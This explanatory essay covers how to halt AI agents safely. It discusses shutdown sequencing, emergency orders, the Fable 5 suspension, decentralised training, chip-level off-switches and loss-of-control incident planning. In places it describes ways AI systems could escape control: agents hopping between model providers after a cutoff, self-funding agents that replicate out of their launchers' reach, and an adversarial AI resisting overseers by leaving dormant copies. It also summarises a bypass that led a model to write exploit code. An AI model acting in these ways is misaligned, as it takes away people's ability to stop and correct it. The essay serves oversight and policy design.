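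A chemical plant holds material that is hot, under pressure or reacting, so operators who cut the power or close a valve at the wrong moment can cause the explosion or leak they were trying to prevent. They therefore shut the plant down in a set sequence, with automatic systems and relief valves as further protection. Engineers commonly design the automatic systems so that a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards a safe condition.

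The layers still depend on people understanding what the instruments show. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, staff attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar drainage problem. The real cause was a toxic chemical, which killed four workers.

On a railway, stopping one train changes what the trains behind it can safely do. Perez found that the 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway required the rear guard of a train stopped on the line to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first, and clip small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

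Modern underground trains do not brake automatically when a passenger pulls the alarm between stations, because it is usually safer to continue to the next platform. At Holland Park in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. The driver received the alarm, but nobody told the passengers, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track.

Halting an AI agent can raise all of these difficulties. The purchasing agents have half-finished transactions, which someone has to close in the right order. They are also connected to other systems. For example, if a retailer halts its purchasing agents but not its sales agents, the sales agents may keep promising goods the retailer can no longer buy. A supplier that reports a shortage and gets no reply may cut off all its customers, including people buying by hand.

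### A safe state for the purchasing agents

A halted system is in a safe state when its unfinished or abandoned work causes no further harm. The EU AI Act's stop-button rule uses the term "safe state" but does not define it or specify the order in which to carry out a stop. According to Perez, no other law in the survey specifies that order either.

To see what the definition requires, suppose an official orders a halt when each of the 40 agents has one $4,800 order in progress. The orders have reached different stages:

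| Stage | Orders | Value | What can still prevent the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is still preparing the order | 12 | $57,600 | Stopping the model or blocking the ordering interface |
| The agent program has the order but has not sent it | 10 | $48,000 | Stopping the program or blocking the ordering interface |
| The supplier has received the order but not accepted it | 8 | $38,400 | Withdrawing the order |
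| The supplier has accepted the order but not shipped it | 6 | $28,800 | The supplier's agreement to cancel |
| The retailer has paid and the goods have left | 4 | $19,200 | Nothing, though the retailer may be able to return the goods |

If the model providers cut off the models, they stop only the first 12 orders. The other 28, worth $134,400, may still go through, exceeding the $100,000 threshold for serious harm. Blocking the ordering interface stops 22 orders and leaves at most $86,400 worth. In this case, where the halt is applied matters more than how completely it disables the agents.

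A reasonable sequence would be:

1. Block new orders, but leave a way to check and cancel existing ones.
2. Switch off automatic restarts and scheduled jobs.
3. Copy the logs and the list of open orders to a place the agents cannot reach.
4. Withdraw the eight unaccepted orders, ask suppliers to cancel the six accepted ones, and resolve any half-completed payments.
5. Shut down the agent programs, cancel their remaining credentials, and check with suppliers that no new orders are arriving.

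Staff or simple conventional software should do the cancelling, because the agents' judgement is in doubt. The first and fourth steps are urgent. Suppose suppliers automatically accept any order that nobody withdraws within five minutes. If staff begin by shutting down the programs' servers and then need 20 minutes to recover the list of orders, all eight unaccepted orders will become binding.

Suppliers could instead adopt the chemical plant's default and let an order lapse unless the retailer confirms it within five minutes. Cutting the power would then cancel the eight orders.

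This sequence suits a buying rush but not every emergency. If the agents were breaking into other companies' computers, staff should cut their network connections first, even if that leaves some work unfinished. Standards for industrial machinery similarly distinguish between cutting a machine's power immediately and bringing it to a controlled stop first.

#### States that do not stay safe

A halted system can also become unsafe. In July 2013 a railway engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters switched it off, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment and fire killed 47 people. Perez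 notes that Canadian and US regulators responded with rules for securing stopped trains.

The equivalent for the purchasing agents might be a payment that stays on hold only while the agent program keeps renewing the hold. Shutting down the program would let the payment through.

A state can also become unsafe over time. A shop that sells garden furniture can probably manage without its purchasing agents for a week, but a pharmacy may run out of a medicine within a day. The pharmacy's system is in a safe state only if someone can take over the ordering. The definition also does not cover harm that has already happened. If the suppliers refuse to cancel the six accepted orders, the system may be in a safe state while other shops still face shortages.

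### The NCSC's advice on emergency controls

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). Formal guidance will replace it. The advice followed several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised.

The NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can halt autonomous activity immediately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. This includes cutting an agent's network access and its connection to the model when necessary. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the agency calls this being able to "pull the plug". Both measures are practical for a retailer because a deployer can take them without waiting for the model provider.

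The rest of the advice would make a halt easier to carry out:

- Organisations should not rely only on safeguards built into the model or the agent framework.
- They should run higher-risk agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks network connections by default where possible.
- They should separate the agent from its supporting systems and from the model, again where possible.
- Each agent should have its own identity and only the credentials its task requires, preferably ones that expire quickly.
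- A named person should be responsible for the agents' operation, and higher-risk activity needs real-time monitoring and someone able to intervene.
- Organisations should log agents' activity and include it in their security monitoring and incident response.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage when a halt misses an agent. A purchasing agent that places six orders an hour could place 144 more, worth $691,200, if its credential lasted another day. If the credential expired after 15 minutes, the agent could place only one or two. But staff should cancel orders through a separate account, or they may lose access when the agent does.

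The advice is for single organisations and is mainly about being able to stop a system. Infosecurity Magazine's account includes no shutdown sequence or test for when to restart.

### The Fable and Mythos suspension

The US order of June 2026 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covered foreign nationals, but everyone lost access because the company carrying out the halt could not limit it to them.

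According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and extended to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The directive took effect immediately, but Anthropic's other models remained available.

#### The two sides' positions

The directive is unpublished, and the government has said little about its reasons. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. When the department lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). His post describes the result the government wanted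 but not the evidence behind the order.

Anthropic thought the evidence was weak and said officials had described it only verbally. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. It also argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt the release of new frontier models.

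Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass method that led to the order. Amazon researchers prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says less capable models found the same vulnerabilities in its tests, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic's new filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

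The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day, 19 days after the suspension began.

#### Why the grading failed

The order targeted people by nationality, but the reported danger was a technique that an American could use just as well. A measure aimed at the technique, such as the filter Anthropic eventually built, would have matched the danger more closely and left most users unaffected. The government may have chosen nationality because export controls were the quickest legal power available.

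The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls to determine their users' nationality. These controls would make it easier to follow a similar order precisely, but they would require companies to collect more personal information and would do little to stop a domestic attacker.

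Much of the case against the order comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in getting its models back. This includes the claim that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. A broad halt can be sensible before the facts are clear, but the public still cannot check whether the evidence justified this one or why it needed to last 19 days.

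### The costs of stopping too much

The suspension most immediately disrupted people who had built the models into their work. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), developers found automated jobs stuck partway through, and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. The order was meant to protect national security, but it pushed some customers towards foreign suppliers, at least for a while.

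A halt can also cause harm that lasts after it ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then issued a second order with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, although the moratorium cannot have caused all of the fall in drilling after such a disaster.

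Perez proposes requiring essential services such as hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum level of service when someone halts the AI they rely on. A hospital, for example, would need to be able to assess and prioritise patients, but would not have to provide all its usual services. This would cost money even when the AI is running, because staff would have to practise the work it usually does.

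A hasty halt can also destroy evidence, because cutting the power may corrupt the logs that show what an agent did. Investigators would then have more trouble finding out what went wrong, and the owner may not know which transactions went through. If the retailers lost the record of the eight orders that suppliers had received but not accepted, their agents might place those orders again after a restart and spend another $38,400.

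The means of stopping a system can become a target. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, about 19 minutes each. A false order to the cloud company would be more serious because it could stop all 40 agents at once, perhaps to a competitor's benefit. Attackers may also want to prevent a stop. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that could reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had accidentally caused a shutdown.

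### Safeguards on the power to stop

Perez proposes that the recipient of a stop command should verify who sent it and whether the sender has the authority to order that particular measure. A retailer's digital signature, for example, should be enough to halt its own agents but not all 40. The check and the halt should run outside the agent, so that the agent can't decide whether to obey or disable the control.

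Authentication takes time and shuts out bystanders, so Perez would require equipment that an agent controls, such as an oven, to have a manual stop that anyone present can use without an account. The two proposals are compatible if the checks are stricter for commands that affect more people. A mistaken order to a cloud company could stop hundreds of businesses, which is far more harmful than spoiling a meal by pressing an oven's stop button by mistake.

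Perez would also delay some irreversible actions, much as Reid and colleagues would delay market orders. A bank could hold certain transfers before settling them, and a storage service could keep deleted files recoverable for a period. Copies of essential records should be kept where the agent cannot change them, so they survive even if the halt fails.

#### Orders that expire

Under Perez's proposal, an emergency order to halt AI agents would state its reasons, identify the activity to stop and limit disruption to other users. Those affected could get a prompt review. The order would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary. The US Clean Air Act similarly limits the environmental regulator's own emergency orders to 60 days. The AI Kill Switch Act would set no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming.

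An automatic expiry date on a halt order makes the authority justify a long halt, but it could also let a dangerous system restart because an official missed a deadline or the evidence was slow to arrive. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how long a justified halt may need to last. The US aviation regulator grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, after two crashes, and lifted the order on 18 November 2020. Under a 60-day limit, the regulator would have had to renew the order ten times.

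An expiring order might still be better for AI if the authority could renew it quickly when the danger persisted. The authority would have to explain at regular intervals what it was waiting for, which the government did not do publicly during the Fable suspension.

#### Conditions for restarting

The order grounding the 737 MAX set no date for the aircraft's return. When the regulator lifted it, each aircraft still needed specified corrections, including software changes, before it could fly again. In 2013 the regulator had let the Boeing 787 resume flying once operators had modified its batteries by an approved method. Perez observes that neither return depended on finishing the accident investigation. The regulator required proof that the risk was gone, and that proof can be available before a full explanation of the accident.

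Sometimes a system can be repaired without halting it. In 2023 the US road safety regulator's recall of about two million Teslas was a software update, and the cars stayed on the road. Leaving a system running is reasonable when the company can deliver the repair quickly and the danger is tolerable until then.

The return of Fable 5 resembled the aviation cases in some ways. Anthropic built a repair, a government body tested it, and access returned in stages, though no statute required this. Perez proposes that each order set the conditions for resuming and name who may certify that the company has met them. Without named certifiers, a company might judge its own repair, or officials might keep adding conditions.

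The purchasing agents might be allowed to restart once the retailers have corrected whatever set off the rush, accounted for every open order and deleted outdated ones. If the agents had been ordering at full speed, a two-hour halt could leave 480 orders waiting, worth about $2.3 million. If the programs saved these orders and the retailers didn't delete them, the agents would restart with another rush.

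Testing this repair is harder than testing a repaired aircraft part because the rush came from 40 agents acting together. The retailers could restart four agents, then 20, then all 40, and watch the total value of attempted orders at each stage. But it takes 21 simultaneous orders to pass the $100,000 threshold, so the first two stages could succeed and the last one still fail.

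## Intervening when no single party controls the system

Halting the purchasing agents in a sensible order and restarting them in stages both require several firms to act together. Sometimes control is divided among identifiable firms, such as the retailers, the model providers and the cloud company. In harder cases, nobody can find a controller, or the person identified no longer has control.

### When the firms are known

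The EU AI Act deals with divided control mainly through notifications. A deployer that suspends a high-risk system because it poses a danger must tell the provider and the authorities, and a provider that corrects such a system must tell its distributors and deployers. Perez points out that the Act sets the order in which the parties hear of a danger but not the order in which they act, and that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

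Suppose three firms must act to halt the 40 agents, and each needs four minutes after it learns of the danger. If each firm learns of it only after the previous firm has acted, the halt takes 12 minutes, and the agents can buy $192,000 worth of stock in the first ten. If all three firms respond to the same signal, the halt takes four minutes, during which the agents spend $76,800.

The duty to act can also pass to a firm that is less able to act. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, legally becomes the system's provider. The original provider then loses that role, even if it still runs the underlying model. The original provider must give the new one the information and technical access needed for compliance, but the Act doesn't mention help with stopping the system.

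#### Joint interruption plans

Perez proposes an interruption plan for systems that involve several parties. Firms would draw it up before deployment, and it would bind every party whose cooperation is needed to halt the system. The emergency plans in existing rules and company policies each cover only one firm's own system. Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on technical access, but only so that the provider can comply with the Act.

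A joint plan allows finely graded intervention because each firm can use the measure it controls most precisely. For the purchasing agents, the retailers might slow their agents once total orders reached $60,000. The model providers would refuse requests from any account that kept ordering at full speed, and the cloud company would switch off machines only if both measures failed. The plan would also name who gives the signal, and that party's power would come from a contract or from a law requiring one.

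A retailer could escape the plan by moving its agents to another cloud company, unless the plan also bound replacements. A retailer that never joined could profit, because its agents could keep buying while its competitors' agents waited. The plan might also raise a competition law problem, since competing buyers would be agreeing on when to stop buying. A regulator may therefore have to write or approve the plan and require every large buyer to join.

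#### Emergency orders to infrastructure operators

A regulator with emergency powers could give orders to firms that have not signed a plan. Perez would let the agency overseeing a system order infrastructure operators to interrupt specified agent activity when necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. These operators could include compute providers, model hosts, and gateways, which carry an agent's requests to its tools. The AI Kill Switch Act instead applies to the company that operates the AI system, and only after an incident has occurred.

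The available grades of intervention depend on who receives the order. A gateway handles individual requests, so its operator could refuse new purchases but let cancellations through. A model host could cut off particular accounts. A compute provider can usually only switch off machines, which may also run other customers' work.

The agency would hold the legal power, and the firms would carry out the halt. Perez warns that a single agency would need a way to reach every firm, decide the order in which they act and check that each action had worked. Dividing the power among agencies would make this harder. Executive Order 14,409, for example, gives AI security tasks to five US officials without naming a lead, and none of them was involved when the Commerce Department's directive led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models.

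Agents may also switch model providers. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today in September 2026 that an agent program cut off from OpenAI could switch to Anthropic, then to a model on a private cloud, and then to a Chinese model. He said such a program needs only 20 to 30 lines of code and can run almost anywhere, so only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee stopping it.

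This seems too pessimistic for most agents. The program may be short, but a purchasing agent also needs accounts with suppliers and access to its owner's money. Suppliers and banks can close those accounts no matter where the program runs.

An order could also overcome firms' reluctance to halt their own customers' work. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that a company would be very unlikely to use a kill switch unless it was liable for not using one.

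### When nobody can be reached

In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) examine systems where a regulator may have no firm to give orders to. They describe six layers of an AI system, each of which can be more or less decentralised.

| Layer | Under central control | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | A company keeps them on its own servers | Anyone can download, alter and share them |
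| Training | One company uses its own machines | Strangers contribute computing power over the internet |
| Compute | The agent runs on a commercial cloud | It runs on machines that anyone may offer for rent |
| Agent program | A vendor sets its instructions and limits | Anyone can copy and change it, or it changes itself |
| Identity | A verified person or firm stands behind the agent | Nobody can trace an owner |
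| Ownership | One owner can change or stop the agent | The agent holds its own funds and nobody can override it |

Hu and Rong argue that partial decentralisation at several layers can put a system beyond control, even if no layer is fully decentralised. This is plausible only if the system can replace whatever remains under central control. For example, an anonymous agent on rented machines is still easy to stop if it depends on one company's model and cannot switch to another.

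Intervention can fail in two ways. An accountability gap exists when an authority cannot find anyone to hold responsible. This differs from the problem of many hands, where the responsible people exist but their shares of responsibility are hard to separate. An incapacitation gap exists when the authority can find someone, but that person cannot alter the running system. Either gap can occur alone. For example, an anonymous agent on an ordinary cloud server has no known owner, but the cloud company can still switch it off.

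Their example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a non-AI program that mixes cryptocurrency payments to hide who paid whom. It runs on Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. In 2024 a court sentenced Tornado Cash co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the program continued to run.

Hu and Rong conclude that punishment had no effect on Tornado Cash's running code. But they also cite research by Cristodaro and colleagues, who found that sanctions sharply reduced the program's transactions because intermediaries complied. In terms of graded intervention, the authorities achieved a strength between 0 and 1 without the cooperation of anyone who controlled the program.

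#### How far such systems exist

The most extreme AI example in the paper is Spore.fun, a population of agents that issue their own cryptocurrency tokens, pay for their own computing and create offspring when their tokens' total market value passes a threshold. They have produced five generations. The agents run in sealed areas of processors that even a machine's administrator cannot see into. According to Hu and Rong, the people who launched the agents cannot inspect them, seize their funds or stop them.

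The account relies on Hu and Rong's earlier study, and it doesn't show that nobody can stop the agents. A machine's owner can't read the data an agent keeps in a sealed area, but can still cut the power. The agent then survives only if it can run on another machine. It also needs people to buy its tokens, so action against the exchanges that trade them might weaken it, much as sanctions weakened Tornado Cash.

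Decentralised training is more developed, though people often confuse it with distributed training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls a run "distributed" when one company coordinates it across several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. That company can still stop the run. In decentralised training, community members contribute machines and no central body coordinates them. New methods make this easier by reducing how much data the machines exchange, often by a factor of up to 500.

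In a fully peer-to-peer training run, the machines would coordinate directly. If one failed, the others would reorganise and continue, and replacements could join without anyone's approval. An authority that seized some of the machines would slow the run but might not end it. However, Kryś and colleagues found that, as of July 2025, no training protocol had become fully decentralised. Most kept either a central server or an organisation that assigned the work, and an authority could intervene at either.

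The largest decentralised models trained from scratch that Kryś and colleagues describe had about 10 billion parameters and performed worse than conventional models of similar size. Hu and Rong report a later one, Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters. Decentralised training has grown beyond its first demonstrations, although size alone does not show how capable a model is.

Stopping a training run also differs from stopping agents. Halting training does not affect agents that use finished models, while agents that use a collectively trained model may still run on an ordinary cloud. Kryś and colleagues argue that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do not by themselves rule out shutdown, because running them at scale still takes specialised machines, mostly in large data centres. A peer-to-peer network for running models could remove that point of control.

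Their argument is stronger for large operations than for small ones. Hu and Rong note that a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer, can run a compressed model with 27 billion parameters. If such a model could handle purchasing, 40 people could run the 40 agents at home, and an order to a cloud company would not affect them. Suppliers could still refuse the agents' purchase orders.

### Controlling what agents depend on

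Hu and Rong propose regulating the people who build the infrastructure that agents use. A rule built into the infrastructure can make an action fail even if no one can find the agent's owner. They describe two draft standards for Ethereum. ERC-8004 would create registries of agents' identities and reputations, and other agents could not use them to find an unregistered agent. ERC-8183 would hold back payment for a job until an evaluator approved the work, and could block a transaction if an agent's reputation was too low.

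The reputation threshold allows some grading, since raising it would exclude more agents. But the standards apply only to agents that use them, and an agent could move to a network with looser rules. Hu and Rong acknowledge this, but argue that a few infrastructure builders are at least easier to reach than many anonymous owners.

#### Registration that an authority can suspend

A government could set up a similar gate by law. Perez cites a 2026 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield that involves suspending an agent's registration indefinitely. Because suspension would not itself stop a running program, it would work only if suppliers, banks and other services had to refuse unregistered agents. Those services would need a quick way to check an agent's status before each transaction.

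*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Werbach's scheme for registering agents in tiers modelled on company law. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also records its function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy, and gives the deployer legal protections to encourage registration. A registrar could in principle suspend one agent, all of one retailer's agents, or every agent above a certain level of autonomy. It could also return an agent to the basic tier instead of excluding it.

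Registration might help with ownerless agents if it allowed those agents to hold funds. *Positive Alignment* (2026), drawing on work by Hadfield and Koh, contrasts making owners strictly liable with letting agents own resources to meet their responsibilities. Under the second arrangement, an authority could seize an agent's funds, much as a court can seize a ship.

As with other bans, an owner could return with a slightly altered agent, or trade with foreign suppliers that do not check registration. The registrar could refuse new registrations from a suspended owner, but it would need reliable proof of each applicant's identity. So far, the EU requires registration only for a narrow class of high-risk systems.

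#### Processors that need renewed authorisation

Registration depends on other businesses refusing to deal with an agent. Controls in processors would instead limit its computing power. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each AI chip. Each block would control a simple but essential operation, such as addition, and work as follows:

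1. The block starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip powers on.
2. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit, and the block stops working when none are left.

The random number stops the owner from reusing an old licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100 chip.

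Petrie makes stopping the default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place. This is an advantage when the controller has disappeared. An authoriser could also grade the intervention by reducing the allowance, for example to half the usual number of operations. Separate keys for different batches of chips could limit which chips are affected.

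However, the blocks cannot distinguish a purchasing agent from a hospital's software on the same chip. They are also slow. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not stop legitimate work. Even with a daily licence, a chip would run for another 12 hours on average after a decision to refuse renewal, if the decision came at a random time of day. This would be far too late to stop a ten-minute buying rush, but it could help against an agent that had been running for months.

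Petrie leaves open who should authorise the chips, but mentions national regulators and countries that have joined an international agreement. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the US think tank CNAS, suggests the manufacturer or a regulator. Fist also told Wired that a licence could depend on a model passing a safety test (Knight, 2024, *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*). Authorisation would then depend on evidence, though somebody would still have to choose the test.

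The CNAS proposal mainly covers data-centre chips, so owners could escape it by using older chips or consumer hardware. The proposal would begin with software updates, then make tampering visible to inspectors, and finally try to prevent tampering. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate security. Petrie (2024) described a version in firmware, a chip's built-in software, that could be ready sooner, but according to the later paper, such versions could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks.

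### The Conficker worm

Volunteers have contained a widely distributed program whose controller nobody could find. The program, Conficker, was a worm, meaning that it copied itself from one computer to another. *Conficker Group Offers Roadmap For Stopping Worm* (Schwartz, 2011) reports that it began spreading in November 2008 and by some estimates infected 15 million computers at its peak. Infected machines checked certain internet domains for instructions, so whoever controlled those domains could command them.

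The Conficker Working Group tried to keep the domains from the worm's author. According to Route Fifty's *Is government the odd man out in cyber defense?* (2011), its members included more than two dozen companies, domain registrars, universities and agencies, among them the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, let registrars set aside any domain the worm might try to contact. It also persuaded Chinese and other foreign registrars to take part, according to *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm*.

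The Conficker Working Group considered preventing the worm's author from gaining control of the infected machines its biggest success and not cleaning those machines its biggest failure, according to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*. Millions of machines were still infected when a government-funded review appeared in January 2011, Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011) reports. The worm's author was still unknown, and the group had to keep blocking domains.

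The group had little authority. One participant, whom Perez quotes from the review, said it "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit". Government agencies were members but contributed little. Another interviewee described their part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", and the government received far more information than it shared, according to Route Fifty. The arrangement worked while registrars in many countries saw cooperation as good for their industry, but it might have failed if one had preferred to keep selling the domains.

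The Conficker case is encouraging because the group contained a system with an accountability gap by controlling something every copy needed. The measure was also well targeted, since it blocked the worm's instructions and left people's computers running. An AI agent would be harder to contain this way because it can continue without instructions from its author. A similar group would have to block the agent's access to something it cannot work without, such as a model, a payment service or the suppliers that accept its orders.

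### Collateral damage

The less precisely an authority can locate a system, the more it may have to shut down around it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sets out responses for catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly. The framework divides them into three classes of severity:

- Class 0 measures include isolating a system and using automatic kill switches.
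- Class 1 measures include emergency controls on computing and cutting a country's networks into separate parts.
- Class 2 measures include shutdowns across several countries and, against an AI system that is deliberately resisting, turning off electricity and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control, such as agents competing for resources faster than people can intervene, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system works against its overseers. The framework uses automatic circuit breakers for accidents and deliberate escalation against adversaries, since an adversary can adapt to each measure. The purchasing rush resembles an accident, but is far smaller than those the framework covers.

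It may be hard to tell the two kinds apart in time. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators took more than a month to publish their account of the agents' apparent purpose. The framework does not cover detection or verification, so it gives little help in making this distinction. A cautious authority could begin with isolation, which suits both kinds, and escalate only if the system resisted.

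Gruetzemacher also warns against lifting containment before removing the threat, because a resisting system might leave dormant copies on other devices. The Conficker group faced a milder version of this problem, since the worm's author could have used the uncleaned machines again if the blocking had stopped. During a long containment of an AI system, people could go without essential services for days. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends strengthening food, medicine and electricity supplies beforehand, which would reduce the harm from a shutdown and make officials more willing to order one when necessary.

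### Concentrated power

Stronger control over infrastructure also gives whoever holds it more power to misuse. Hu and Rong worry that chip makers and the maintainers of shared software could govern AI with less accountability than public regulators. They would require such controls to rest on legitimate authority, be transparent and open to challenge, and prevent anyone from gaining arbitrary power over others.

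Petrie suggests protecting authorisation keys by requiring several independent parties to sign each licence, so that stolen keys are less useful and no single party can run the chips alone. The number of signatures required also determines how many parties can cause a shutdown by refusing to sign. If three of five parties must sign, any three can stop the chips, but if all five must sign, any one can.

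Decentralised AI is partly a response to this danger. Kryś and colleagues say its benefits include counterbalancing the largest companies and allowing training on private data without handing it over. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the leading ones and society develops adequate defences. Both conditions could change. Hu and Rong point out that nobody can recall open weights once others have copied them. Perez finds that no law in the survey addresses the websites that distribute models. A law covering these websites could slow the spread of a dangerous model but would leave existing copies in use.

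### Working across borders

Activity can also move to countries with looser rules. Hu and Rong note that Bitcoin mining did so after China banned it in 2021. Derek Bambauer, another University of Florida law professor, told USA Today that a US kill-switch law could make foreign AI products more attractive. This is less of a problem for processor controls. A few allied countries make the most advanced chips, so CNAS thinks only they would have to coordinate.

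Chatham House, a policy institute in London, thinks binding global rules on autonomous systems are decades away at best and recommends preparing for a crisis in the meantime. Governments could draft agreements in advance and adopt them when an emergency creates the political will. The precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used in cooling. A full draft existed years before countries were ready to accept it.

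Chatham House proposes that each country create emergency powers that take effect under predefined conditions, subject to courts and strict transparency rules. These powers would let officials demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions. Across borders, it suggests rapid-response teams of experts and private channels between governments. The teams would start among allies because allies have agreements for sharing intelligence. Their AI safety institutes also already work together.

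Teams of allies would have limited reach if an agent moved to a country outside the group, but a government can still act at its own border. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, direct the state internet regulator to have other bodies take technical measures against services from outside the mainland that break the rules. A similar power could stop foreign purchasing agents from ordering from domestic suppliers, although the agents could still buy elsewhere.
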